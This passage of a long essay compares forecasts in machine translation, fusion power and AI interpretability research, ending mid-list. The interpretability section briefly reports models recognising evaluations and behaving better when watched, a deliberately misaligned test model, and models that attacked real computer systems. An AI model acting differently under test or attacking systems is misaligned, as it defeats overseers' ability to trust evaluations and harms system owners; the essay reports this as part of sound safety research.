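| Delivery | 109 days on average, including editing | 50 pages in 15 days from the quickest regular service |
| Intelligibility, from 1 to 9 | 4.7 to 5.7, unedited | 7.4 to 8.3 |
| Readers' comprehension of physics texts | 29 percent lower unedited, 13 percent lower edited | Baseline |

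The intelligibility scores come from an experiment by the psychologist John Carroll. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian rated sentences from three human and three machine translations of the same book. A score of 5 meant that a reader could get the general idea "only after considerable study". Some machine-translated sentences scored higher than some human ones, but every human translation had a higher average than every machine translation.

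The committee also calculated when unedited output would save money. It cost $7.63 per 1,000 Russian words, $13.97 less than the cheapest human service at $21.60. But people took twice as long to read it, which wasted about 80 cents of each reader's time, so a translation with 18 or more readers lost money overall. One agency sent about 90 percent of its translations to 175 readers, and would have lost about $126 on every thousand words of those translations.

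There was no shortage of human translators. The cheapest service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in a typical month. ALPAC's case against machine translation therefore rested partly on how little the government needed it, and would have been weaker for a customer with more to translate.

ALPAC concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It recommended funding computational linguistics as a science, without judging it by its foreseeable contribution to translation. It also recommended practical work on evaluating translations, speeding up human translators and giving them aids such as computer-made glossaries. Pierce separately suggested spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics.

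Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that the ALPAC report ended substantial US funding of machine translation for about twenty years, and that an interest in the subject became "almost shameful". The decline had begun before the report, since Georgetown received no funding after 1963 and projects at three other universities had also closed. A group at the University of Texas continued until 1975. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a few American institutions were still working on machine translation.

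Hutchins agrees that the translations were poor and that ALPAC was right to doubt them, but objects that it considered only the US government's need for Russian documents and ignored international business. He also faults the committee for printing sentences from the 1954 system beside recent output and remarking that the older ones were more readable. The comparison was unfair because the newer programs were translating ordinary scientific text and two of the four were still experimental. It does show how little could be learned about ordinary text from the 1954 results.

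### From rules to language models

Systems based on hand-written rules had limited uses. From 1977, one translated Canadian weather forecasts, which have a small vocabulary and repeat the same sentence patterns. Another, Systran, descended from one of the experimental programs whose output ALPAC had printed. The US Air Force and the European Commission adopted it in the 1970s, mainly to give readers a rough version or editors a first draft.

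Around 1990 a group at IBM replaced the rules with statistics. Given a French sentence f, its program searched for the English sentence e with the highest value of P(e) × P(f | e). P(e) is the probability that someone would write e in English, and P(f | e) is the probability that f would be its French translation. The program estimated both from large collections of text, chiefly the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages. The idea of using statistics dates back to at least 1960, when Bar-Hillel's *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* included a section criticising their "overestimation".

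In the mid-2010s neural networks became the main method of machine translation. A neural system learns to translate by adjusting a very large number of internal values until its output resembles the human translations in its training data. Google began moving its translation service to this method in 2016. The following year its researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and tested it mainly on translation.

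Language models train on far more text than earlier translation systems did, and most of it is not translation. They learn a great deal about the world from this text, including the sizes of toy boxes and playpens, and they translate Bar-Hillel's sentence without difficulty. He was right that good translation depends on such knowledge, but he wrongly assumed that people would have to write it all down for the machine.

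The best systems now match or beat ordinary professional translators on many texts. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual competition whose organisers deliberately picked difficult material that year. Professional annotators judged the results for 15 language pairs, and the human translation reached the top-ranked group in only six. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall. The leading systems still had trouble with non-standard writing, specialist terms and grammatical gender in some languages.

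The change came quickly. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) re-examined earlier rounds in which annotators had marked individual errors. The human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but the best machine beat it in all three pairs in 2024. Annotators also found at least one error in 19 to 87 percent of the human-translated segments, depending on the language pair, so a machine can win these contests without equalling the best translator available.

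Dostert's overrun ratio depends on what counts as success. For his longer estimate of five years, the ratio is 4.6 if success means translating the Canadian weather forecasts. It is about 10 if success means free online translation of general text, which became widely available in the mid-2000s, and 14 if it means the 2024 results.

### A failed approach and an intractable problem

ALPAC had good evidence that the approach of its day was failing. After eight years of work, Georgetown still needed human editors in 1962 to produce usable text, and the edited version cost more than an ordinary translation. Rule-based systems never reached human quality on general text, so the committee's judgement of them has held up well.

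To show that computers could never translate well, someone would have needed an argument that covers every method. Poor results from one method were not enough, as Papert argued against Dreyfus. Bar-Hillel came closest to offering such an argument, but his only covered programs whose knowledge people had to enter by hand.

ALPAC wrote that nobody could rule out a sudden success in machine translation, though it thought one very unlikely. It quoted Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at MIT and was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical, but said it was "anybody's guess how soon" researchers would acquire the necessary knowledge. The committee thought it wise to keep working on the problem "in the name of science". According to Hutchins, the public and many scientists nevertheless came away believing that machine translation had failed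 for good.

Whether the funding cut delayed the solution is harder to judge. People who think it did can point out that the raw material for a statistical method already existed on paper. The government's cheapest translation service published 273,449 pages in the 1964 fiscal year. At the Air Force's price of about $4 per 1,000 words, typing in a million pairs of twenty-word sentences would have cost around $160,000. By comparison, ALPAC estimated that the government spent $20 million on machine translation and related subjects over ten years, and Hutchins estimated $12 million to $13 million. A small programme could have built such a collection and trained people to use it, but the stigma discouraged people from entering the field.

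The opposing view is that the computers were not ready. The magnetic drum that held the 1954 dictionary could store about 41,000 characters, roughly fifteen pages of print. Computers improved quickly, but IBM's group still found its calculations demanding in 1990. Its members came from speech recognition, where statistical methods already worked, so the decisive idea did not depend on translation funding. Europe and Japan kept funding translation research after 1966 without solving the general problem. The European Community's large Eurotra project ran from the late 1970s to the early 1990s and never produced a working system for general use.

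The European and Japanese experience is the best evidence that the cut saved money, because it shows roughly what another twenty years of rule-based work would have produced. It is weaker evidence about a statistical programme, since few people anywhere tried one. Such a programme might have produced the IBM method some years earlier, though probably not in the 1960s. It would also have fitted ALPAC's advice to stop funding translation systems and keep funding basic research on language.

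## Fusion power: seventy years of dates and conditions

Supporters of machine translation can argue that its funders gave up too early, and supporters of fusion power have a stronger version of that argument. In 1976 American planners published completion dates for several budgets, and the government then spent much less than any of those dates required.

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei into heavier ones. The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, which fuses at more than 100 million degrees Celsius. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas of separate nuclei and electrons. Solid walls would cool it, so researchers hold it in magnetic fields, or use lasers to crush a fuel pellet so fast that it burns before it flies apart.

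### Two forecasts of twenty years

In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha opened a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva. He predicted that within two decades "a method will be found for liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner", a forecast reprinted in IAEA (2008), an International Atomic Energy Agency anniversary booklet. He pointed out that Enrico Fermi had built the first fission reactor less than fifteen years earlier. By 1955 a fission plant near Moscow was generating electricity. Bhabha was taking an outside view, but his reference class had only one member, fission, which was an easier problem because it needs no extreme temperature.

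Time (1955) reported the forecast as useful electric power by 1975, and added that Bhabha considered it conservative. If he meant an experiment that released more energy than it put into the fuel, that happened in 2022, and the overrun ratio is about 3.4. If he meant useful electricity, the goal is still unmet and the ratio is at least 3.5.

Bhabha also lacked the best evidence, because the American, British and Soviet programmes were secret. *50 Years of Fusion Research* (Meade, 2009) dates the first signs of trouble with unstable plasmas to 1954. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission and had access to the American results, called fusion power a long-range project.

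Britain's ZETA, at Harwell, was then the largest fusion machine in the world. In August 1957 it began to emit neutrons, which deuterium releases when it fuses. According to ITER's *Sixty years ago* (2018), John Cockcroft, the head of British nuclear research, told 400 reporters the following January that he was "90 percent certain" the neutrons came from fusion. The American physicist Lyman Spitzer immediately noted that the measurements contradicted theory. Less than four months later Harwell conceded that instabilities in the plasma had produced the neutrons.

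At the January announcement, according to Time, Cockcroft said that fusion power would take at least ten years and perhaps 50, and that "twenty plus" was the most reasonable guess. In September, after the retraction, he told a second Geneva conference that it might well take ten years to get as much energy out as went in. He thought it would take at least ten more to learn whether an economic power station was practicable. His estimate was only slightly more cautious than before he lost his main experimental result, which suggests that it had never depended on that result. That same month an IAEA official, H. de Laboulaye, wrote in an internal memo that industrial fusion was "very far away", if any of the existing approaches would work.

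### The 1976 plan and its five budgets

In the late 1960s Soviet researchers announced much better results from the tokamak, a ring-shaped magnetic chamber, and a British team confirmed them. The energy crisis followed, and the US budget for magnetic fusion rose from $39.7 million in 1973 to $316.3 million in 1977.

In the middle of this boom, the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration wrote *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976). The plan's goal was a demonstration reactor, a power station that industry could copy. The planners said that others would decide the funding, so they described five levels of effort. The last column below converts the federal budgets listed in *OFES and DP Budgets for Fusion, 1953-2002* into the plan's 1978 dollars.

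| Level of effort | Demonstration reactor runs | Planned cost from 1978 | Actual spending from 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Research at an arbitrary level | Perhaps never | None listed | |
| II. Moderate growth | About 2005 | $16.2 billion | About $5 billion by 2002 |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion | $4.6 billion by 1998 |
| IV. Accelerated | About 1993 | $14.8 billion | $4.0 billion by 1993 |
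| V. Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion | $3.5 billion by 1990 |

Levels II, III and IV had nearly the same total cost, about $15 billion each. The planners treated the reactor as a roughly fixed amount of work that a larger annual budget would finish sooner. The faster schedule added much to the total cost only at Level V.

Actual spending stayed above Level II until 1979, fell below it in 1980 and never caught up. In 1982 the programme received about $328 million of the $755 million planned under Level III. In 1995, the most expensive year of the Level III plan, it received $166 million instead of $1,041 million.

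In the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980, the U.S. Congress found that progress was "limited by the funds made available rather than technical barriers" and called for the budget to double within seven years. Dean (2004), in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, writes that the government never implemented the act, because the energy crisis was ending as President Carter signed it. By the time the U.S. Department of Energy (1985) published a new plan, the goal of a working reactor by 2000 no longer guided the programme.

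### How far the missing money excuses the dates

Stephen Dean chaired the group that planned the 1976 programme, so he has a stake in its reputation, but his defence of it is good. The planners stated the funding condition in advance, and the money didn't come. They wrote that at the lowest level of effort a practical fusion power system "might never be built", which is consistent with what has happened so far.

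However, a forecast whose condition nobody met has not been confirmed either. One way to test the plan is to compare what the programme achieved with what it spent, regardless of dates. By 1998 the government had spent about as much as it would have spent by 1985 under Level III. The planners expected to have finished two machines for that money: the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton and a larger successor to test ignition or serve as a prototype power reactor. TFTR started running in 1982, about a year and a half late, but nobody built its successor. The programme therefore achieved less than planned for the money it received.

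Defenders can reply that most of a small budget goes to keeping laboratories open, which leaves little for construction. Changes of direction also wasted money. At Livermore, in California, the government spent about $370 million building a different kind of magnetic machine, then closed it in 1986 without running it.

If money had been the only problem, each year without it should have delayed the reactor by about a year. In 1976 the Level III reactor was planned for 1998. In 1990 a government panel recommended a target of 2025, so the date had slipped by 27 years in 14 years. Part of the change came from lower ambitions. The panel assumed a budget of $620 million in 1996, which after inflation was little more than half of what Level II had allowed for that year. The rest may reflect a better understanding of the difficulty, but the two plans differ too much to separate these causes.

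The planners were also rather confident about the technical side. Under Level III, they projected a tokamak reactor in 1995 in their optimistic case and 2005 in their pessimistic case. Those dates were 19 and 29 years away, and the machine depended on plasmas nobody had yet produced. The planners also allowed for results so poor that the programme would have to stop and reassess, but they gave no date for that case.

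The usefulness of a conditional forecast depends on who reads it. Congress controlled the budget, so it needed to know what each level of spending would buy. An electricity company deciding in 1976 whether to plan for fusion also needed to know how likely Congress was to provide the money. If the planners had given the 1998 reactor a 70 percent chance of success with full funding, and full funding had a 20 percent chance, the company should have estimated a 14 percent chance that the reactor would be fully funded and succeed.

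People could have roughly estimated the second figure. *Reflections on Fusion's History*, a later account of the US programme, found that every sharp rise in funding over 30 years followed an outside event, and that scientific results brought small increases at best. A budget that had grown eightfold because of an energy crisis was likely to shrink when the crisis ended.

### The triple product and what it leaves out

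While the predicted dates for fusion power moved further into the future, researchers could point to a measure that kept improving. It comes from the Lawson criterion, which the British physicist John Lawson worked out in the 1950s to describe the conditions a plasma must meet to be a useful source of power. The criterion relates the energy a plasma yields to its density n, its temperature T, and its energy confinement time τ, which measures how long the plasma keeps its heat.

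The calculation for ignition, the point at which a plasma keeps itself hot, is a balance between heating and loss. When deuterium and tritium fuse, a fifth of the energy goes to a helium nucleus, which stays in the plasma and heats it. The heating in each cubic metre is ¼n²⟨σv⟩E, where E is the energy of the helium nucleus and ⟨σv⟩ measures how readily the nuclei fuse at a given temperature. The plasma holds 3nT of heat per cubic metre and loses it at a rate of 3nT/τ. If we ignore losses by radiation, heating keeps up with loss when

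nτ ≥ 12T / (⟨σv⟩E).

Multiplying both sides by T puts the triple product, nTτ, on the left and 12T²/(⟨σv⟩E) on the right. Between about 100 and 200 million degrees, ⟨σv⟩ rises roughly in proportion to T², so the right-hand side hardly changes, and the triple product alone can be used to judge how close a plasma is to ignition. For example, a plasma at 170 million degrees with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, about 250,000 times thinner than air, has to keep its heat for about two seconds to ignite.

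According to the IAEA, the triple product had doubled every 1.8 years since the invention of the tokamak, slightly faster than Moore's law as usually stated. In 1995 a presidential panel cited a 100-millionfold increase in fusion power over 20 years. The American Institute of Physics reported that the panel judged it reasonable to aim for a demonstration reactor by about 2025 and commercial plants by about 2040, if the money was available.

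A power station needs much more than a good plasma. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, call the Lawson criterion only one of many equally important factors in whether a design becomes commercially viable. The 1976 planners knew this too. They listed 21 things that a demonstration reactor required, and only four were physics. The others included:

- materials, because most of the energy leaves the plasma as fast neutrons, which damage the reactor's structure and make it radioactive;
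- tritium, which is so rare that a reactor has to make its own from lithium;
- plant availability and maintenance, because a power station has to run for most of the year and its operators have to repair parts too radioactive to approach;
- economics, because a working reactor is of little use to a utility if its electricity costs too much.

A rising triple product gave almost no information about these requirements. Researchers had good reasons to begin with the plasma, since a power station would be useless if its plasma never produced net energy. The mistake was to infer a date for the power station from progress on the plasma alone. The 1976 plan included a separate machine for testing engineering and materials, but the government never built it, so some of that work also stalled for lack of money.

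Even as a measure of plasma performance, the triple product can mislead. In *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, Wurzel and Hsu (2025) warn that density and confinement time can be traded against each other, but temperature cannot be traded against either. TFTR set the tokamak record for triple product in 1996, with an exceptionally hot plasma, and still holds it. But the Joint European Torus (JET) in England came closest of any tokamak to breaking even, in 1997, with a lower triple product. The American experiment MagLIF has since reached a triple product that would mean breakeven in a hot enough tokamak, but its plasma was far too cold.

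### Two projects that got their funding

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Livermore is a test case of a fusion project that did receive its funding. It is part of the US nuclear weapons programme, which raised its spending on laser fusion and related methods from $177 million in 1995 to $508 million in 1999 while the magnetic fusion programme shrank. In 2004 Dean reported that the goal was to ignite a fuel pellet at NIF around 2010.

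NIF did not achieve a gain above 1 until December 5, 2022, when its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target and the fuel released 3.15, a gain of 1.5. Measured from the time of Dean's report, the overrun ratio was 3. In April 2025 NIF reached a gain of 4.13. Wurzel and Hsu stop plotting NIF's triple product after a shot in August 2021, because once the fuel burns well it blows itself apart sooner, so the triple product falls and no longer tracks progress.

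These gains count only the laser light that reaches the target as input. TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) puts the electricity that the lasers used in 2022 at about 422 megajoules, while press reports at the time gave about 300. On either figure, the fuel released roughly 1 percent as much energy as the lasers used. The 2025 shot would have had to release about 35 to 50 times as much energy to match the electricity used, before any losses in converting heat to electricity. NIF's designers were not trying to save power, and modern lasers are much more efficient, but a power station would also have to repeat the shot several times a second.

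ITER, a large tokamak that 34 countries are building in southern France, has had steadier funding than the American programme, although its members have sometimes been slow to pay. When the members signed the agreement in 2006, they expected a first plasma in 2016. The project has since revised its schedule several times.

| Schedule | First plasma or start of research | Deuterium-tritium operation | Years still to go |
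|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2019 | 2027 | 17 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 | 19 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 | 15 |

Over fourteen years, the expected wait for operation with real fuel shrank by only two years. The delay is somewhat smaller than the second column suggests, because the 2024 schedule starts research with a more complete machine. Much of the delay came from faulty components and the difficulty of coordinating factories on three continents. Large construction projects of every kind also tend to run late.

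NIF and ITER both overran badly even though they had most of their funding. They are only two cases, but they make it hard to believe that full funding would have produced a demonstration reactor in 1998. We are still waiting for one, and full funding would much more plausibly have shortened that wait by some years or decades.

### Company dates in late 2026

Private investors now provide much of the money. Fusion companies raised $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, compared with $3.3 billion in all of 2025, according to the data firm PitchBook. The Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* cites an industry survey that gives a lower figure for 2025, $2.2 billion, and a total of nearly $9 billion since 2021. That total is roughly $2.5 billion in 1978 dollars, more than half of what the US government spent on magnetic fusion between 1978 and 1998. More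 than 50 companies share it, so no single design has had a budget close to what the 1976 planners wanted. Most of the companies surveyed expect a commercially viable plant by 2035.

Helion Energy has set the earliest prominent date, saying it will supply electricity to Microsoft in 2028. In 2021 it said its seventh prototype, Polaris, would demonstrate net electricity in 2024. It missed that date. As of September 2026, no fusion experiment had produced more electricity than its facility consumes, according to a Financial Times article excerpted in nuclear-news' *Nuclear fusion’s moment of truth* (2026). Helion has kept its 2028 target, which leaves little time to turn a late prototype into a power plant.

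Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts. In 2021 the company expected SPARC to produce net energy from its plasma in 2025. Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, writes on the company's behalf that SPARC will start operating "in coming months". According to the company, outside experts who reviewed the design doubted only that it could build the superconducting magnets, and it has now tested thirteen of them. SPARC is designed for a gain above 10, which leaves a wide margin for reaching the gain of 1 that marks net energy.

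This is a company's account of its own prospects, but the argument is reasonable. SPARC relies on decades of tokamak data, and the new part, the magnets, has worked in tests. SPARC's gain will also be easy to check, but it will be measured only against the energy delivered to the plasma, as NIF's was measured only against the energy delivered to the target. SPARC will not generate electricity. The company's first power plant, ARC, will have to breed tritium, which researchers have so far done only in laboratory conditions.

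Scientists outside the companies generally give later dates. Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, is "confident" that a pilot plant could produce net electricity by the late 2030s. He expects about ten years of testing for such plants and a commercial reactor around mid-century. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, says connecting a fusion plant to the grid "will never happen" in the next five to ten years. Both work for publicly funded projects that compete with the companies for attention, though neither has investors to persuade.

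The physicist John Holdren has worked on fusion for almost six decades and hopes it will succeed. In the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy*, he calls talk of early commercial success "far over the top". He worries that investors who expect quick returns will commit the field to dead-end designs, and that their disappointment will delay fusion further. Holdren also chaired the 1995 panel that considered 2025 a reasonable date for a demonstration reactor if the money was available. The government cut the fusion budget by about a third the following year.

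## Interpretability: how estimates of its difficulty have changed since 2020

Mechanistic interpretability has no agreed end point, unlike fusion, where researchers agree on what a finished power station would do. Interpretability researchers have changed their minds several times since 2020 about how hard their task is. Much of the argument is about whether people can understand a network's neurons, its smallest parts, one at a time.

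A neuron in a neural network multiplies each of its inputs by a number, adds the results and passes the total through a fixed function. The output is called its activation, and researchers say the neuron fires when its activation is large. Training sets the multipliers automatically, so nobody decides what a neuron will respond to. A large language model contains hundreds of thousands of neurons or more.

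### Hope from an image model

In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI published *Zoom In*, a study of InceptionV1, an image-classification network. They found neurons that fired for recognisable things such as curves, wheels and cars, and traced some of the connections between them. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes one circuit, a group of connected neurons that carries out one step of the network's work. In this circuit, the car neuron fires when wheel neurons are firing below the car and other visual signals also fit. If the whole network worked like this, researchers could read it piece by piece, as a programmer reads unfamiliar software.

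Some neurons did not fit this picture. The best known fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron with several apparently unrelated triggers polysemantic. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls that almost no neuron in the network's last layer was easy to interpret. The hope of 2020 therefore came from the readable parts of a single image model, and the researchers who held it already knew that other parts were hard to interpret.

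### Superposition

Olah and Amodei left OpenAI to start Anthropic, where their team turned to language models in 2021. They soon understood some of the neurons, but Amodei writes that the vast majority were "an incoherent pastiche of many different words and concepts".

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. Activations of 0.5 and 0 mean "dog", while activations of 1 and 0.5 mean "apple". When two concepts occur together, the network may confuse them with a third, as when "dog" plus "heart" looks like "apple". But most concepts are absent from most texts, so these errors are rare and the benefit of representing more concepts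 outweighs them. In 2022 Anthropic researchers studied a very small network that had to store 400 features with 30 neurons, and showed that superposition can arise in training when each feature is rare.

If large models also work this way, studying a single neuron reveals very little, and researchers have to untangle the whole layer first. Two measurements from 2023 seemed to confirm this. In a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI, GPT-4 described what made each neuron of the older GPT-2 fire, then used the description to predict the neuron's activations. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7 percent of the neurons were interpretable. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a person rated the neurons of a small language model for interpretability, from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about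 it. One neuron fired for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

Both results depended on the explainer (the person or program describing each neuron) as well as on the neurons. A neuron gets a low score if it has no single function or if the explainer misses its function.

Bricken and colleagues also found that a neuron can be polysemantic without any superposition. Suppose a network with a single on-off neuron has to predict the next word in four equally likely situations, each with a different right answer. If the neuron turns on only in situation A, the network always gets that word right but has to guess among three words the rest of the time. Its average loss, which measures how little probability it gives to the right word, is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on in both A and B, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is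 ln 2, or about 0.69. Training reduces the loss, so it favours the neuron that responds to two unrelated situations. Bricken and colleagues concluded that no change of design would make every neuron in a language model respond to only one thing.

### Sparse autoencoders

The remaining option was to untangle the neurons with a second network. A sparse autoencoder converts the activations of a layer into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and then rebuilds the original activations from that list. If x stands for the activations of all the neurons in the layer, the autoencoder approximates it as

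x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed combination of neurons (a feature), and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activations and large values of f, so most values of f are zero for any given text. Researchers hope that each of the few active features stands for one recognisable concept.

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of activations from a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, which they called the simplest language model they "profoundly don't understand". The autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 features. The team studied 4,096 features from one autoencoder in detail and judged the typical feature to be interpretable. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, described the next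 main obstacle as "engineering rather than science". That was a strong claim about tractability, since extra money and staff usually help more with engineering problems than with scientific ones.

By 2024 Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. When its researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If so, the researchers had found at most about 3 percent of them.

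About two weeks before the Claude 3 Sonnet paper appeared in May 2024, Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, published probabilities for ten things that Anthropic's next autoencoder paper might do. He gave 80 to 99 percent to three fairly easy ones, such as showing features that look meaningful to a reader, and 5 to 25 percent to seven harder ones, such as finding and repairing a harmful behaviour. The paper did only the three easy things. His probabilities added up to 3.74 expected successes, so he scored the paper −0.74 and said that it had fallen short of his expectations.

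That shortfall is weak evidence by itself, because Casper's own probabilities implied about a one-in-three chance that none of the seven harder results would appear, assuming they were independent. His list was more useful for separating results that look convincing from results that solve a practical problem. The paper's only result that solved a practical problem was a hand-picked demonstration.

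### Amodei's forecast and Anthropic's goal

Amodei's April 2025 essay describes an "MRI for AI", a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI. He wrote that, on the field's current trajectory, he "would bet strongly in favor of interpretability reaching this point within 5-10 years", which means between 2030 and 2035. He also gave Anthropic's goal, which is to get to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

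Neither date has arrived, and both statements will be hard to score. "Bet strongly" could mean a 70 percent chance or a 95 percent chance. Researchers can't tell whether a tool detects most of a model's problems without knowing how many there are, and they know that only when they have planted the problems themselves. Amodei also expected that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, so his forecast could come true too late for the systems that worried him.

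By late 2026 the tools were finding some real problems. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe activations in ordinary English and another to rebuild the activations from the description. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model had apparently recognised a test without mentioning this in its output. On a benchmark that used a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents with the method did better than agents without it.

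Anthropic's researchers also use interpretability to investigate why its models attacked real computer systems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes this as forensic work, which starts after something has gone wrong. Newer models also solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so there is more for the tools to find. These results are useful but fall well short of showing that anyone can reliably detect most of a model's problems. Anthropic has about a year left, even if "by 2027" means the end of that year.

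### Google DeepMind's change of direction

On 1 December 2025 the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped pursuing the complete reverse-engineering of neural networks. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, wrote that they were disappointed by the progress of such work, both their own and other people's. They listed several obstacles:

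- Superposition was still unsolved, especially when a concept is spread over several layers.
- Autoencoders rebuilt activations with a significant error that showed "no signs of going away".
- When researchers disabled one part of a model, other parts compensated, which made experiments hard to interpret.
- Models increasingly worked through long conversations and used outside tools, so a full explanation had to cover much more.

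Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and judged their progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations from few features. They wrote that in the first six months they learned little about whether the method would give them an interpretable picture of a model. They learned more from practical tests. They had predicted that a classifier built on features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't. Autoencoders remained useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as a hidden goal.

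Nanda and colleagues took their main example of a better approach from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0 percent, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers found a pattern in its activations that went with recognising tests, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 percent. They had derived the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and far more elaborate autoencoders did no better. Nanda and colleagues concluded that researchers can do useful safety work with a very incomplete understanding of a model, and should judge their methods by proxy tasks like this one.

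They did not claim that complete reverse-engineering was impossible. They called it "one bet among several" and said they wanted their research to pay off within about ten years. Leo Gao of OpenAI published a defence of the ambitious goal within days. Gao argued that researchers were finding simpler and more faithful circuits, and that an understanding of mechanisms was more likely than practical techniques to remain valid as models changed. Gao also argued that this understanding would help most where behaviour cannot settle a question, such as whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) had recommended relying on behavioural tests in the near term, but also investing seriously in interpretability because those tests would eventually fail.

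A year after DeepMind, Anthropic's team described a similar change. Lindsey wrote on 3 December 2026 that the team had historically aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but now gave more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The reasons Lindsey puts first concern urgency, including the recent incidents and the growing amount of reasoning that models do not write down. DeepMind's team said both that its agenda looked too hard and that other work had become more pressing, but only the first reason is evidence about tractability.

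### The return to neurons

While these teams were changing direction, other researchers reported that neurons were much easier to interpret than the field had believed. A layer of a language model first computes its neurons' activations and then mixes them into an output for later layers. Earlier researchers had made the mistake of comparing autoencoder features with the mixed output, where the neurons are no longer separate. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the activations themselves.

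They tested subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model should give "does" a higher probability than "do". They ranked neurons by their influence on this choice, then fixed all but the most influential at their average activation. If the model still gave the right verb the higher probability, the unfixed neurons were enough to explain its behaviour on that task. They also ran the reverse test, fixing only the most influential neurons and checking that the right verb was no longer favoured.

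Circuits built from activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from the mixed outputs. With a better method of estimating influence, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons reproduced its behaviour almost perfectly, and neurons did as well as autoencoder features. The comparison is careful, though it covers only four simple sentence patterns. Arora and colleagues also studied how the model names the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small groups of neurons for the intermediate step, the state, and could change the model's answer by changing those neurons.

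Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a much broader claim in October 2026. Preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B suggested that about 90 percent of neuron poles (the positive or negative sign of a neuron's activation) have one main job and another 7 percent have two related jobs. Researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. Cammarata believed that much of what looked like a mixture of unrelated jobs was a single job that had gradually expanded. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

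Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements in network design, keeping the size and training data the same, and found that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, and larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds. If superposition were the explanation, the smaller networks should have packed unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape common to both, according to a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article in *Media Monitor* (2026).

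The 90 percent figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak a response the auditor includes. One neuron fires strongly for the Titanic and weakly for other voyages and for steam engines, so a strict auditor might count three jobs for it. Cammarata describes the number as a rough indication and the essay as a working hypothesis.

In November Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a more technical study of a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations they studied, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. They also traced which earlier neurons made each neuron fire and how later ones used its output. Most neurons had a single function or one that mattered far more than the rest, although some were genuinely polysemantic.

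AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A second model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Tigges and colleagues disabled a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values guessed from the description, which repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage to the model's predictions.
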